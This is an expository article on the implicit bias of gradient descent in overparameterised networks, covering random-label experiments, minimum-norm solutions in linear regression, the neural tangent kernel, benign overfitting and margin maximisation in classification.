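# The implicit bias of gradient descent in overparameterised networks, and generalisation bounds that depend on the training algorithm

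## Many networks fit the same training data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numerical parameters, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples, but what matters in use is the network's output on inputs outside that set. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some of these settings rather than others, although no term in the training objective favours them. Theorists study it because it may explain why large networks work on new data, and because a useful guarantee about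 performance on new data probably has to take it into account.

### Training error, test error and gradient descent

The usual theory assumes that all examples, old and new, are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network labels wrongly, and the true error is the probability that it labels a fresh draw wrongly. Because the distribution is unknown, researchers estimate the true error by the test error, which is the error on examples held back from training. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and researchers train on 50,000 of them and hold back 10,000. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, so it equals the true error when a network fits its training data perfectly.

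Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the training examples. It stands in for the error rate because, unlike a count of mistakes, it responds to tiny changes in the weights. Its gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

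The number η is the step size, or learning rate, and the initial weights θ(0) are normally drawn at random. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in common use, each step computes the gradient on a minibatch, a random sample of perhaps a hundred examples, instead of the whole training set. Each step therefore takes less computation but is noisier. The final weights can depend on the initial weights, the step size and the order of the minibatches.

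### Why a perfect fit settles so little

A network's architecture is its fixed layout, meaning the number of layers, their widths, and how they connect. The hypothesis class of an architecture is the set of all functions it can express by varying its weights. An interpolant, or interpolating solution, is a setting of the weights that fits every training example. An overparameterised network has enough parameters to have many interpolants for its training data.

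Even a linear model with two weights can fit the same training data in many ways. Its output on the input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the label 2, any pair of weights that adds up to 2 is an interpolant. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98) all have zero training error, but on the new input (1, 0) they give 1, 2 and 100.

Neural networks have the same freedom, even with surprisingly few weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n distinct examples with d input values each. The construction uses ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. All n hidden units share one set of d input weights, which places every example at its own point on a line. The n thresholds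 are spaced so that the first example along the line switches on one unit, the second switches on two, and so on. The first unit's output weight can therefore give the first example its label, the second unit's output weight can correct the remaining error at the second example, and each later unit can do the same for its own example without changing the output for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this requires about 102,000 weights, while the smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on it had 1.2 million.

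### The classical route from training error to test error

If a function is fixed before the data are drawn, its training error is an average over n independent examples, so it approaches the true error as n grows. This reasoning fails for a function chosen by training, because training uses those same examples and may choose a function that happens to do well only on them. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once, including whichever one training returns.

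For two-way classification the best guarantee of this kind that depends only on the class has, in the form that Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) give in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, the following shape. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function h in the class H satisfies

|true error of h − training error of h| ≤ C √( (VC(H) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here C is a constant and δ is the chance, set in advance, of drawing an unrepresentative training set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, VC(H), measures the richness of the class as the largest number of inputs that the functions in H can label in every possible way. The practical lesson was to keep the class small relative to the data, or to add a penalty that discourages complicated functions. Once VC(H) exceeds n, the right-hand side is of order one or more, and the bound is vacuous because an error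 rate can never exceed one. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a small class is necessary for a guarantee that holds over all possible distributions, but a particular large class may still do well on a particular kind of data.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the networks people train are less flexible in practice than in theory. They trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the real data and once on a copy with every label replaced by a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The architecture, optimiser, step-size schedule and number of examples stayed the same. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising them one at a time.

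The CIFAR-10 results below use no data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
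| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer and needed no retuning. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. The networks could also fit noise in place of the images. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, training error still went to zero, and test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased.

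The generalisation gap of the Inception network is about 14 points on the true labels and about 90 on the random ones. A bound computed only from the architecture and the number of examples is the same for both runs, so it must be at least about 90 points.

The 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, defines effective capacity as the size of the set of models that the learning procedure can reach. In the random-label runs, ordinary SGD reached the memorising solutions without difficulty. This is evidence against a small effective capacity, and so against the idea that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the class.

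Explicit regularisation, meaning penalties and other constraints that researchers deliberately add, does not seem to account for the good results either, though the evidence is more mixed. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only modestly, from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, a large loss but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. In one case a penalty did prevent memorisation, as AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

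### Good and bad fits to the same labels

The random-label runs change the training labels, so they do not compare two fits to the same data. To make that comparison, we can apply the two-layer construction to all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with true labels on the 50,000 training images and wrong labels on the 10,000 test images. The resulting network fits the training set perfectly and gets every test image wrong. Training, however, produces networks that fit the same training set and do well on the test images. The hypothesis class of any sufficiently large network contains both kinds, so zero training error does not determine test error. The test error depends on which interpolant training returns.

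SGD can reach global minima that generalise badly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, gave the copies random labels, and trained a network until it had memorised them. Starting from those weights, they then trained the network as usual on the true labels. A ResNet18, a common convolutional network, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both this start and a random one, but its test accuracy was 56.0% from the memorised weights, against 84.8% from random ones. The distance between its initial and final weights, relative to the size of the final weights, was about 0.21 from the memorised weights, compared with 0.95 from the random start. Plain SGD seems to have changed the memorising network only enough to fit the true labels.

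With data augmentation and weight decay, the two starts led to nearly the same test accuracy, 94.2% and 94.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than the field had recognised. Their data support this for bad starting points. But from a random start, which practitioners use, SGD without any of these aids still found a solution that labelled about 85% of new images correctly.

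### Implicit bias

The idea that training itself limits overfitting predates the random-label experiment. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used no explicit regularisation and trained until the loss reached zero. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the width grew further, although by the classical account the extra units could only add room for overfitting.

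To test whether wider networks did better only because they could express the true pattern more accurately, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and relabelled the whole dataset with its predictions, so that a tiny network could express the target exactly. Test error still kept falling as they widened the networks beyond the size needed for zero training error. This happened even when they randomised 5% of the labels, although they ran this variant on only 2,000 training examples.

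Their explanation was that the optimisation was "implicitly biasing us toward low-norm models", meaning networks whose weights are small overall. A wider layer would then help because it allows a fit with smaller total weight. They offered this as a conjecture, by analogy with a simpler model, and admitted that they did not know the right measure of complexity. Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, now means more generally that a training procedure ends at some interpolants rather than others, although no penalty term favours them. This definition does not imply that those interpolants are good. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many accounts call these solutions "simple" and then treat that label as a guarantee of low test error, which would need a separate argument.

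Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that as a model grows, its test error can fall, then rise until the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. This pattern is known as double descent. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, describes the second fall as a suspected consequence of implicit bias.

A preference among interpolants need not come from the optimiser. In the ResNet18 experiment, changing only the initial weights shifted test accuracy by 29 points. Architecture also matters. Without regularisation, the small Inception network and the three-layer fully connected one both fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly with SGD, but their test accuracies differed by 33 points. The data also limit generalisation, since no preference helps when the labels are random. Neyshabur and colleagues got almost identical behaviour from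 batch conjugate gradient descent, which uses no minibatches, suggesting that minibatch noise was not essential in their networks.

Neyshabur and colleagues also asserted, without measuring it, that the vast majority of a large network's interpolants would overfit badly. If so, avoiding them would depend mostly on the optimiser. The assertion now looks doubtful in at least some settings. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that weights drawn uniformly at random from those that interpolate the training data do well on new data, given enough examples, when a much smaller network can explain the labels.

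## Linear regression: gradient descent finds the fit nearest its starting point

In linear regression, the model's output on an input x is w·x, the sum of the input values multiplied by their weights, and the usual loss is the squared error. A short proof shows that, with more weights than training examples, gradient descent ends at the interpolant closest to the initial weights in Euclidean distance.

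### The proof

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the training inputs, each a list of d numbers with d larger than n, and let y₁, …, yₙ be their labels. Suppose that no input is a weighted sum of the others, so that an interpolant exists whatever the labels are. The loss and its gradient are

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The bracketed term in the gradient is a single number, the current error on example i. Every gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs, and each step adds another such sum to the weights. So w(t) − w(0) always stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums.

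Now suppose the weights converge to an interpolant w∞, and let v be any other interpolant. Both give the output yᵢ on xᵢ, so (v − w∞)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. This makes v − w∞ perpendicular to every training input, and so to everything in their span, including w∞ − w(0). By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖v − w(0)‖² = ‖v − w∞‖² + ‖w∞ − w(0)‖²

so v lies farther from the start than w∞ does. If training starts from zero, w∞ is the minimum-norm interpolant, the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

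The weights do converge if the step size is small enough. Write X for the matrix whose rows are the inputs and K = XXᵀ for the n-by-n table of their dot products. One step multiplies the list of training errors by I − ηK, which shrinks the errors to zero whenever η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K. The limit has a closed form:

w∞ = w(0) + XᵀK⁻¹(y − Xw(0))

*Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) derives the same limit for gradient descent started from zero by treating each singular value of X separately, and shows that the iterates' distance to this limit shrinks geometrically.

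The step size does not appear in the formula. Minibatches don't change the result, because a gradient computed on some of the examples still lies in the span. From a zero start, the result also holds with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. For this model and loss, if training converges to a perfect fit, only the starting point affects which fit it finds.

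### A worked example

Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and label 5. The weights that fit it exactly form the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Gradient descent can move the weights only along the direction (2, 1), so from (0, 0) it reaches (2, 1). If it starts at (1, 0) instead, the initial output is 2, which is 3 too low. Moving by (2, 1) would raise the output by 5, so gradient descent moves three fifths of that distance and stops at (2.2, 0.6).

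Coordinate descent and sign descent, also started from zero, reach other solutions. Coordinate descent changes only the weight whose partial derivative is largest in absolute value. Here the first partial derivative is always twice the second, so only the first weight changes, and the algorithm ends at (2.5, 0). Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. If its steps shrink with the error, it ends at (5/3, 5/3).

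| Algorithm | Start | Final weights | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0) | (2.2, 0.6) | 5 | 0.6 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Sign descent | (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 1.67 |

When started from zero, gradient descent minimises the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm of the weights, coordinate descent minimises the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), and sign descent minimises the largest absolute value (the ℓ∞ norm).

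### Which other algorithms have a simple rule

All three algorithms are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length in a chosen norm. With one training example, steepest descent finds the interpolant that is smallest in that norm, but with two it can fail to do so. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm from zero on the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) with labels 1 and 10. The final weights depended on the step size, and even in the limit of tiny steps they were not the interpolant with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm. Coordinate descent can likewise miss the interpolant with the smallest ℓ1 norm when there are several examples.

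A general result does hold for mirror descent. This algorithm uses a potential ψ, a strongly convex function of the weights, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of to w:

∇ψ(w(t+1)) = ∇ψ(w(t)) − η ∇L(w(t))

With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖² this is ordinary gradient descent. For any such potential, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if mirror descent reaches an interpolant, it is the one that minimises the Bregman divergence from the start,

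D(w, w(0)) = ψ(w) − ψ(w(0)) − ∇ψ(w(0))·(w − w(0))

The Bregman divergence is a kind of distance built from ψ, and for ordinary gradient descent it is half the squared Euclidean distance. If training starts where ψ is smallest, the limit is the interpolant with the smallest ψ. The earlier proof applies with ∇ψ(w) in place of w. The difference ∇ψ(w(t)) − ∇ψ(w(0)) stays in the span of the inputs, and only the interpolant that minimises the divergence has this property.

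For example, the entropy potential ψ(w) = Σⱼ (wⱼ ln wⱼ − wⱼ) gives an algorithm that multiplies each weight by a factor at every step instead of adding to it. Started from the potential's minimum at (1, 1), on the input (2, 1) with label 5, it ends near (1.82, 1.35), while gradient descent from the same point ends at (1.8, 1.4). The potential ψ(w) = (1/q) Σⱼ |wⱼ|^q, for q of at least 2, gives an algorithm that, started from zero, converges to the interpolant of smallest ℓq norm. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) builds on this result.

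Mirror descent adds up the gradients before applying a nonlinear map, so their sum stays in the span. Steepest descent in a general norm applies a nonlinear map to each gradient before adding up the results, so the sum can leave any fixed subspace. With one training example, all gradients lie along one line, so the order makes no difference and the simple rule still holds.

Some changes to mirror descent break the guarantee. Gunasekar and colleagues found that if momentum acts on the weights w instead of on ∇ψ(w), the endpoint depends on the momentum setting. Natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that changes with the weights, can follow the same path as mirror descent when the steps are tiny, but with larger steps it generally ends at a different point.

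### Why very wide networks can behave like linear models

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but near its initial weights θ₀ it is approximately so:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the d entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), one per weight, though it is still a nonlinear function of x. If training stays close enough to θ₀ for the approximation to hold throughout, the network is in the kernel regime, and the proof above applies to it.

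Width can keep a network close to its linear approximation during training. Suppose a two-layer network's output is the sum of its m hidden units' outputs, divided by √m. Training can change the network's output by about 1 by changing each unit's output by about 1/√m, because m such changes add up to √m, which is then divided by √m. The linear approximation's error in each unit is of the order of the square of that unit's change, or 1/m. Summed over m units and divided by √m, these errors come to about 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens.

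Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved a version of this for fully connected networks of any depth in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019). If the step size is small enough, the training path of a network of width m stays within a distance of order 1/√m of the path of its linear approximation. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. As the width grew, the relative change in the weights fell as 1/√m in the first and last layers and as 1/m in the layers between.

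The function that training selects depends on the gradients at θ₀ only through their dot products:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

Jacot and colleagues introduced this function in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. With squared loss, the linearised network converges to

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the initial function, X stands for the training inputs, and y − f₀(X) lists the initial errors. This is the closed form from linear regression with Θ in place of the dot product between inputs. Define the norm of a change to the initial function as the length of the shortest weight displacement that produces it. Gradient descent then selects the smallest change, in this norm, that corrects all the initial errors. The random initial function does not disappear. It survives in the predictions on new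 inputs, so two wide networks with different random starts still disagree there.

Width alone does not put a network in this regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the cause is scale, and that almost any smooth model whose initial output is zero enters the regime if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant. Their criterion for the squared loss is that

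(initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

should be far below 1, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α. For two-layer networks the criterion also shows why the factor 1/√m matters. If the sum over units has the factor 1/m instead, the ratio need not vanish as m grows, and the infinitely wide network can still change its features.

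Lee and colleagues found close agreement between finite networks and their linear approximations, including for a wide residual network (a convolutional design with connections that skip layers). Chizat and colleagues found that pushing ordinary networks into the linear regime made them predict worse. When they fitted a two-layer network to data generated by three ReLU units in 100 dimensions, test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. Deep convolutional networks for image recognition also got worse, and did no better than some classical linear methods. The linear regime therefore describes some networks exactly, but probably doesn't explain why the best ones work. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) similarly concludes that the linear regime explains how training can select an interpolant that predicts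 well, but that other infinite-width limits, in which features change, can outperform it.

### Is a small norm a good choice?

Vardi gives a standard argument for preferring a small norm: known bounds on the test error of linear predictors improve as the norm shrinks, so an algorithm that minimises the norm also minimises the bound. But the norm depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose we record the second input in the worked example in units ten times smaller, so that the training input becomes (2, 10) and the new input (0, 10). The minimum-norm weights are now about (0.10, 0.48), and the prediction for the new input is 4.8 instead of 1. Whether a small norm helps therefore depends on how the inputs vary and on where the true pattern lies.

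Bach works out a case in which it helps little. The n training inputs are Gaussian with d independent coordinates, each of variance 1. The labels equal w*·x plus noise of variance σ², where w* are the true weights. The expected excess error of the minimum-norm fit, meaning its squared error on new data beyond that of w* itself, is

- σ² d / (n − d − 1) if d ≤ n − 2
- σ² n / (d − n − 1) + ‖w*‖² (d − n)/d if d ≥ n + 2

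For n = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖w*‖² = 4, these formulas give:

| Weights d | Error from fitting noise | Error from missed signal | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite | | infinite |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.36 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

The peak near d = n and the fall beyond it are the second half of double descent. Near d = n there is almost no choice of interpolant, and the only available fit may need very large weights to reproduce the noise in the labels. With more weights, the fit can spread the noise over many directions, so the smallest interpolant has a moderate size. The peak depends on using this particular fit. Bach warns that other ways of choosing an interpolant may show no second descent, and notes that an explicit penalty on the weights, tuned separately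 for each model size, removes the peak in a related model with random features.

The last column also shows that the minimum-norm fit predicts poorly on such data. Beyond d = n, its excess error never falls much below 3, while a model that always outputs zero has an excess error of 4. This is because the fitted weights lie in the span of the n random inputs, which the proof also used, and the projection of w* onto that span has on average only a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*.

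### Benign overfitting

The minimum-norm fit can do much better when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out exactly when it fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts nearly as well as the true weights, an outcome they call benign overfitting. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Two quantities measure how many weak directions remain after the k strongest:

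r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both simply count the remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. When k* is small compared with n, the noise adds an excess error that is, up to constant factors,

σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The term n/R_{k*} is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions, and it is small when there are far more weak directions than examples. For the fit to recover the signal as well, r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, must be small compared with n. Overfitting is benign when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero as n grows.

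For example, take 1,000 training examples, one strong input of variance 1 that determines the label up to noise of variance σ², and a million irrelevant inputs of variance 0.0001 each. Using the irrelevant inputs to fit noise increases the norm of the weights, so the minimum-norm fit behaves almost like a regression on the strong input alone with a penalty on its squared weight. The penalty equals the total variance of the irrelevant inputs, which is 100, and shrinks the estimated weight to about 1,000/1,100, or 91%, of its true value. The million tiny weights fit all the noise in the training set, but their contributions mostly cancel on a new input and add only about 0.001σ² to the error.

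In Bach's example every direction has the same variance, so no set of low-variance directions can absorb the noise without losing the signal. Bartlett and colleagues also show that, for a fixed infinite-dimensional distribution with variances λ_k = 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. The conditions are far less strict in finite dimensions. If the variances decay exponentially but a small amount of equal noise is added to each of p input coordinates, overfitting is benign when p is much larger than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, though not exponentially small.

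These conditions concern the data, which supports the objection by Sterkenburg and colleagues that a single model's low norm does not by itself guarantee good predictions. The theorems also do not transfer directly to wide networks. The neural tangent kernel can have the slowly decaying variances that benign overfitting requires, but its features violate the assumption by Bartlett and colleagues that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates.

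Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that minimum-ℓp-norm fits can overfit benignly for every p above 1, under conditions much like those for the Euclidean norm. The result fails for p = 1. When each input coordinate takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, the excess error of the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit can grow in proportion to σ² log n, although earlier work had found benign overfitting for Gaussian inputs. In a small experiment with 75 examples and 2,000 features, the ℓ1 fit was clearly worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fits, even though the true function used a single feature, which should suit a norm that favours sparse weights.

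### What a single ReLU changes

The span argument fails when the model has a ReLU, even a single unit with output max(0, w·x). An example with w·x below zero contributes no gradient, so the set of examples that contribute can change during training. Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021, using three data points in three dimensions, that no general rule of the minimum-norm kind describes the limit of training a single ReLU unit with squared loss. But Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network does reach the minimum-norm solution when the training inputs are perpendicular to one another.

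Random inputs in very high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this case in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, their assumptions require the dimension to be at least a large constant times n². Training starts from small weights w that make w·x slightly positive on every example. The first step raises w·x on the examples with positive labels and pushes it below zero on those with negative labels, which stay inactive for the rest of training. Gradient descent then performs linear regression on the positive examples alone and ends at the interpolant of those examples nearest to w(1), the weights after the first step.

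Gradient descent's solution is close to the minimum-norm solution but not equal to it. The minimum-norm solution must output zero on examples with negative labels, which requires only that w·x be zero or less there. Gradient descent keeps the full contribution that these examples made to the weights in the first step. Lai and colleagues proved that the distance between the two solutions is of order √(n₋/V), where n₋ is the number of negative labels and V is the total variance of the inputs. The two solutions are the same when there are no negative labels.

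The distance between the solutions, which the paper describes as very close, shrinks as V grows. But the minimum-norm weights have a length of order √(n₊/V), where n₊ is the number of positive labels. When the labels are balanced, the distance is therefore a roughly constant fraction of that length, however high the dimension.

The starting point also matters more than in the linear case. If a positive example starts out inactive, it can stay inactive, and a single unit then gets stuck at a solution that does not fit that example. With two units of opposite output sign and suitable small initial weights, one unit fits the positive labels and the other fits the negative ones, but the pair never reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly. For more than two units, Lai and colleagues have results only when the units start out active on separate sets of examples.

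## Classification: gradient descent favours a large margin

With squared loss, training can reach zero loss at finite weights and stop there. Most classifiers instead train on the logistic loss or on its version for many classes, the cross-entropy loss, and neither ever reaches zero. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a linear model that predicts the sign of its output w·x. The logistic loss is

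L(w) = Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ))

The score of example i is yᵢ w·xᵢ, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The data are linearly separable if some weights w* make every score positive. As in regression, such weights exist whenever no input is a weighted sum of the others.

On separable data, the loss has no minimum at any finite w, because a small step in the direction of w* raises every score and so lowers every term of the loss. The gradient is therefore never zero, and gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit. The predicted classes depend only on the direction w/‖w‖, because the length of w does not affect the sign of w·x. Many directions separate the data, and the loss goes to zero as w grows along any of them.

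### The closest examples decide the direction

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator. The margin of a linear classifier is its smallest score divided by ‖w‖, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The direction with the largest margin is also the direction of the shortest weights that give every example a score of at least 1:

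minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i

Write ŵ for the solution, which is the classifier known as the hard-margin support vector machine.

For large scores the logistic loss is almost exactly exp(−score), so each example pushes the weights in the direction yᵢxᵢ with a strength of about exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). Suppose the direction of the weights settles while their length keeps growing. An example at distance 1 from the boundary then pushes about 150 times harder than one at distance 2 when the weights have length 5, and about 22,000 times harder at length 10. Eventually only the closest examples, the support vectors, have any noticeable effect.

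From then on, the weights move only by sums of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Because the weights grow without limit, this movement swamps the starting point and everything that happened early in training. After rescaling, so that the closest examples have a score of exactly 1, the limit has the form

ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ = 1

For a linear model, only the maximum-margin solution meets these conditions.

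This sketch assumes that the direction has a limit, which the full proof must establish. Soudry and colleagues write the weights as w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t) and show that the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. In the exceptional cases it grows no faster than ln ln t. The logarithm arises because the score g of a support vector grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g), and the solution of dg/dt = e^(−g) is g = ln t plus a vanishing correction.

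In linear regression the starting point affects the final fit, but here neither the starting point nor the step size affects the limiting direction. Soudry and colleagues needed the step size to be small, but Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, state the result for any fixed step size. The limiting direction does depend on the loss and the algorithm. With losses that fall off only polynomially, distant examples keep some influence and the direction does not tend to the maximum margin. Sign gradient descent, for example, favours a margin measured in the ℓ∞ norm, as *Watch Your Step* (2026) recounts.

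### How slowly the direction converges

After t steps, the norm of the weight vector is of order ln t and the loss is of order 1/t. The direction of the weight vector and the margin converge more slowly, with their distances from the limiting direction and the maximum margin shrinking as 1/ln t.

To illustrate these rates, suppose we have two examples with label +1, at (1, 0) and (0, 2). We train on the exponential loss exp(−score) from zero by gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. The weights at time t are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t). The maximum-margin solution is (1, ½).

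| Time t | Loss | Length of weights | w₂/w₁ (limit 0.5) | Angle to the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 3.0 | 0.774 | 11.2° |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 8.1 | 0.600 | 4.4° |
| 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 15.8 | 0.550 | 2.3° |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 31.2 | 0.525 | 1.1° |

Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000 the loss falls by a factor of a thousand, while the angle only halves. Halving the angle again requires squaring the training time. Real training runs therefore stop well short of the limit that the theorem describes, though they are moving towards it.

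The growing weights also explain why the average loss on held-out data can rise while the error rate stays level or falls. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies a new example, the score on that example becomes more and more negative, so its loss grows like ln t. Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum.

| Epoch | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
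|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

So a rising validation loss is a poor reason to stop training if only accuracy matters. The table is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy, because almost all of the improvement came before the training error reached zero, and the last 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 points.

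### Homogeneous networks

The linear argument relies on the fact that longer weights give larger scores without changing any prediction. Some deep networks share this property. A network f is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L:

f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ)

A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) is homogeneous of order L, because each layer contributes one factor of c and a ReLU passes positive factors through unchanged. To compare weights of different lengths, we divide by the length raised to the same power, which gives the normalised margin:

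γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) / ‖θ‖^L

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied training from the moment when the network classifies every training example correctly. With the exponential loss, summed over examples, it is enough that the loss has fallen below 1. The normalised margin itself can dip briefly, so they tracked a smoothed version,

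γ̃(θ) = ln(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L

which differs from γ by at most ln n / ‖θ‖^L for n examples. Since the weights grow without limit, this difference vanishes. Lyu and Li proved that the smoothed margin never falls under gradient flow.

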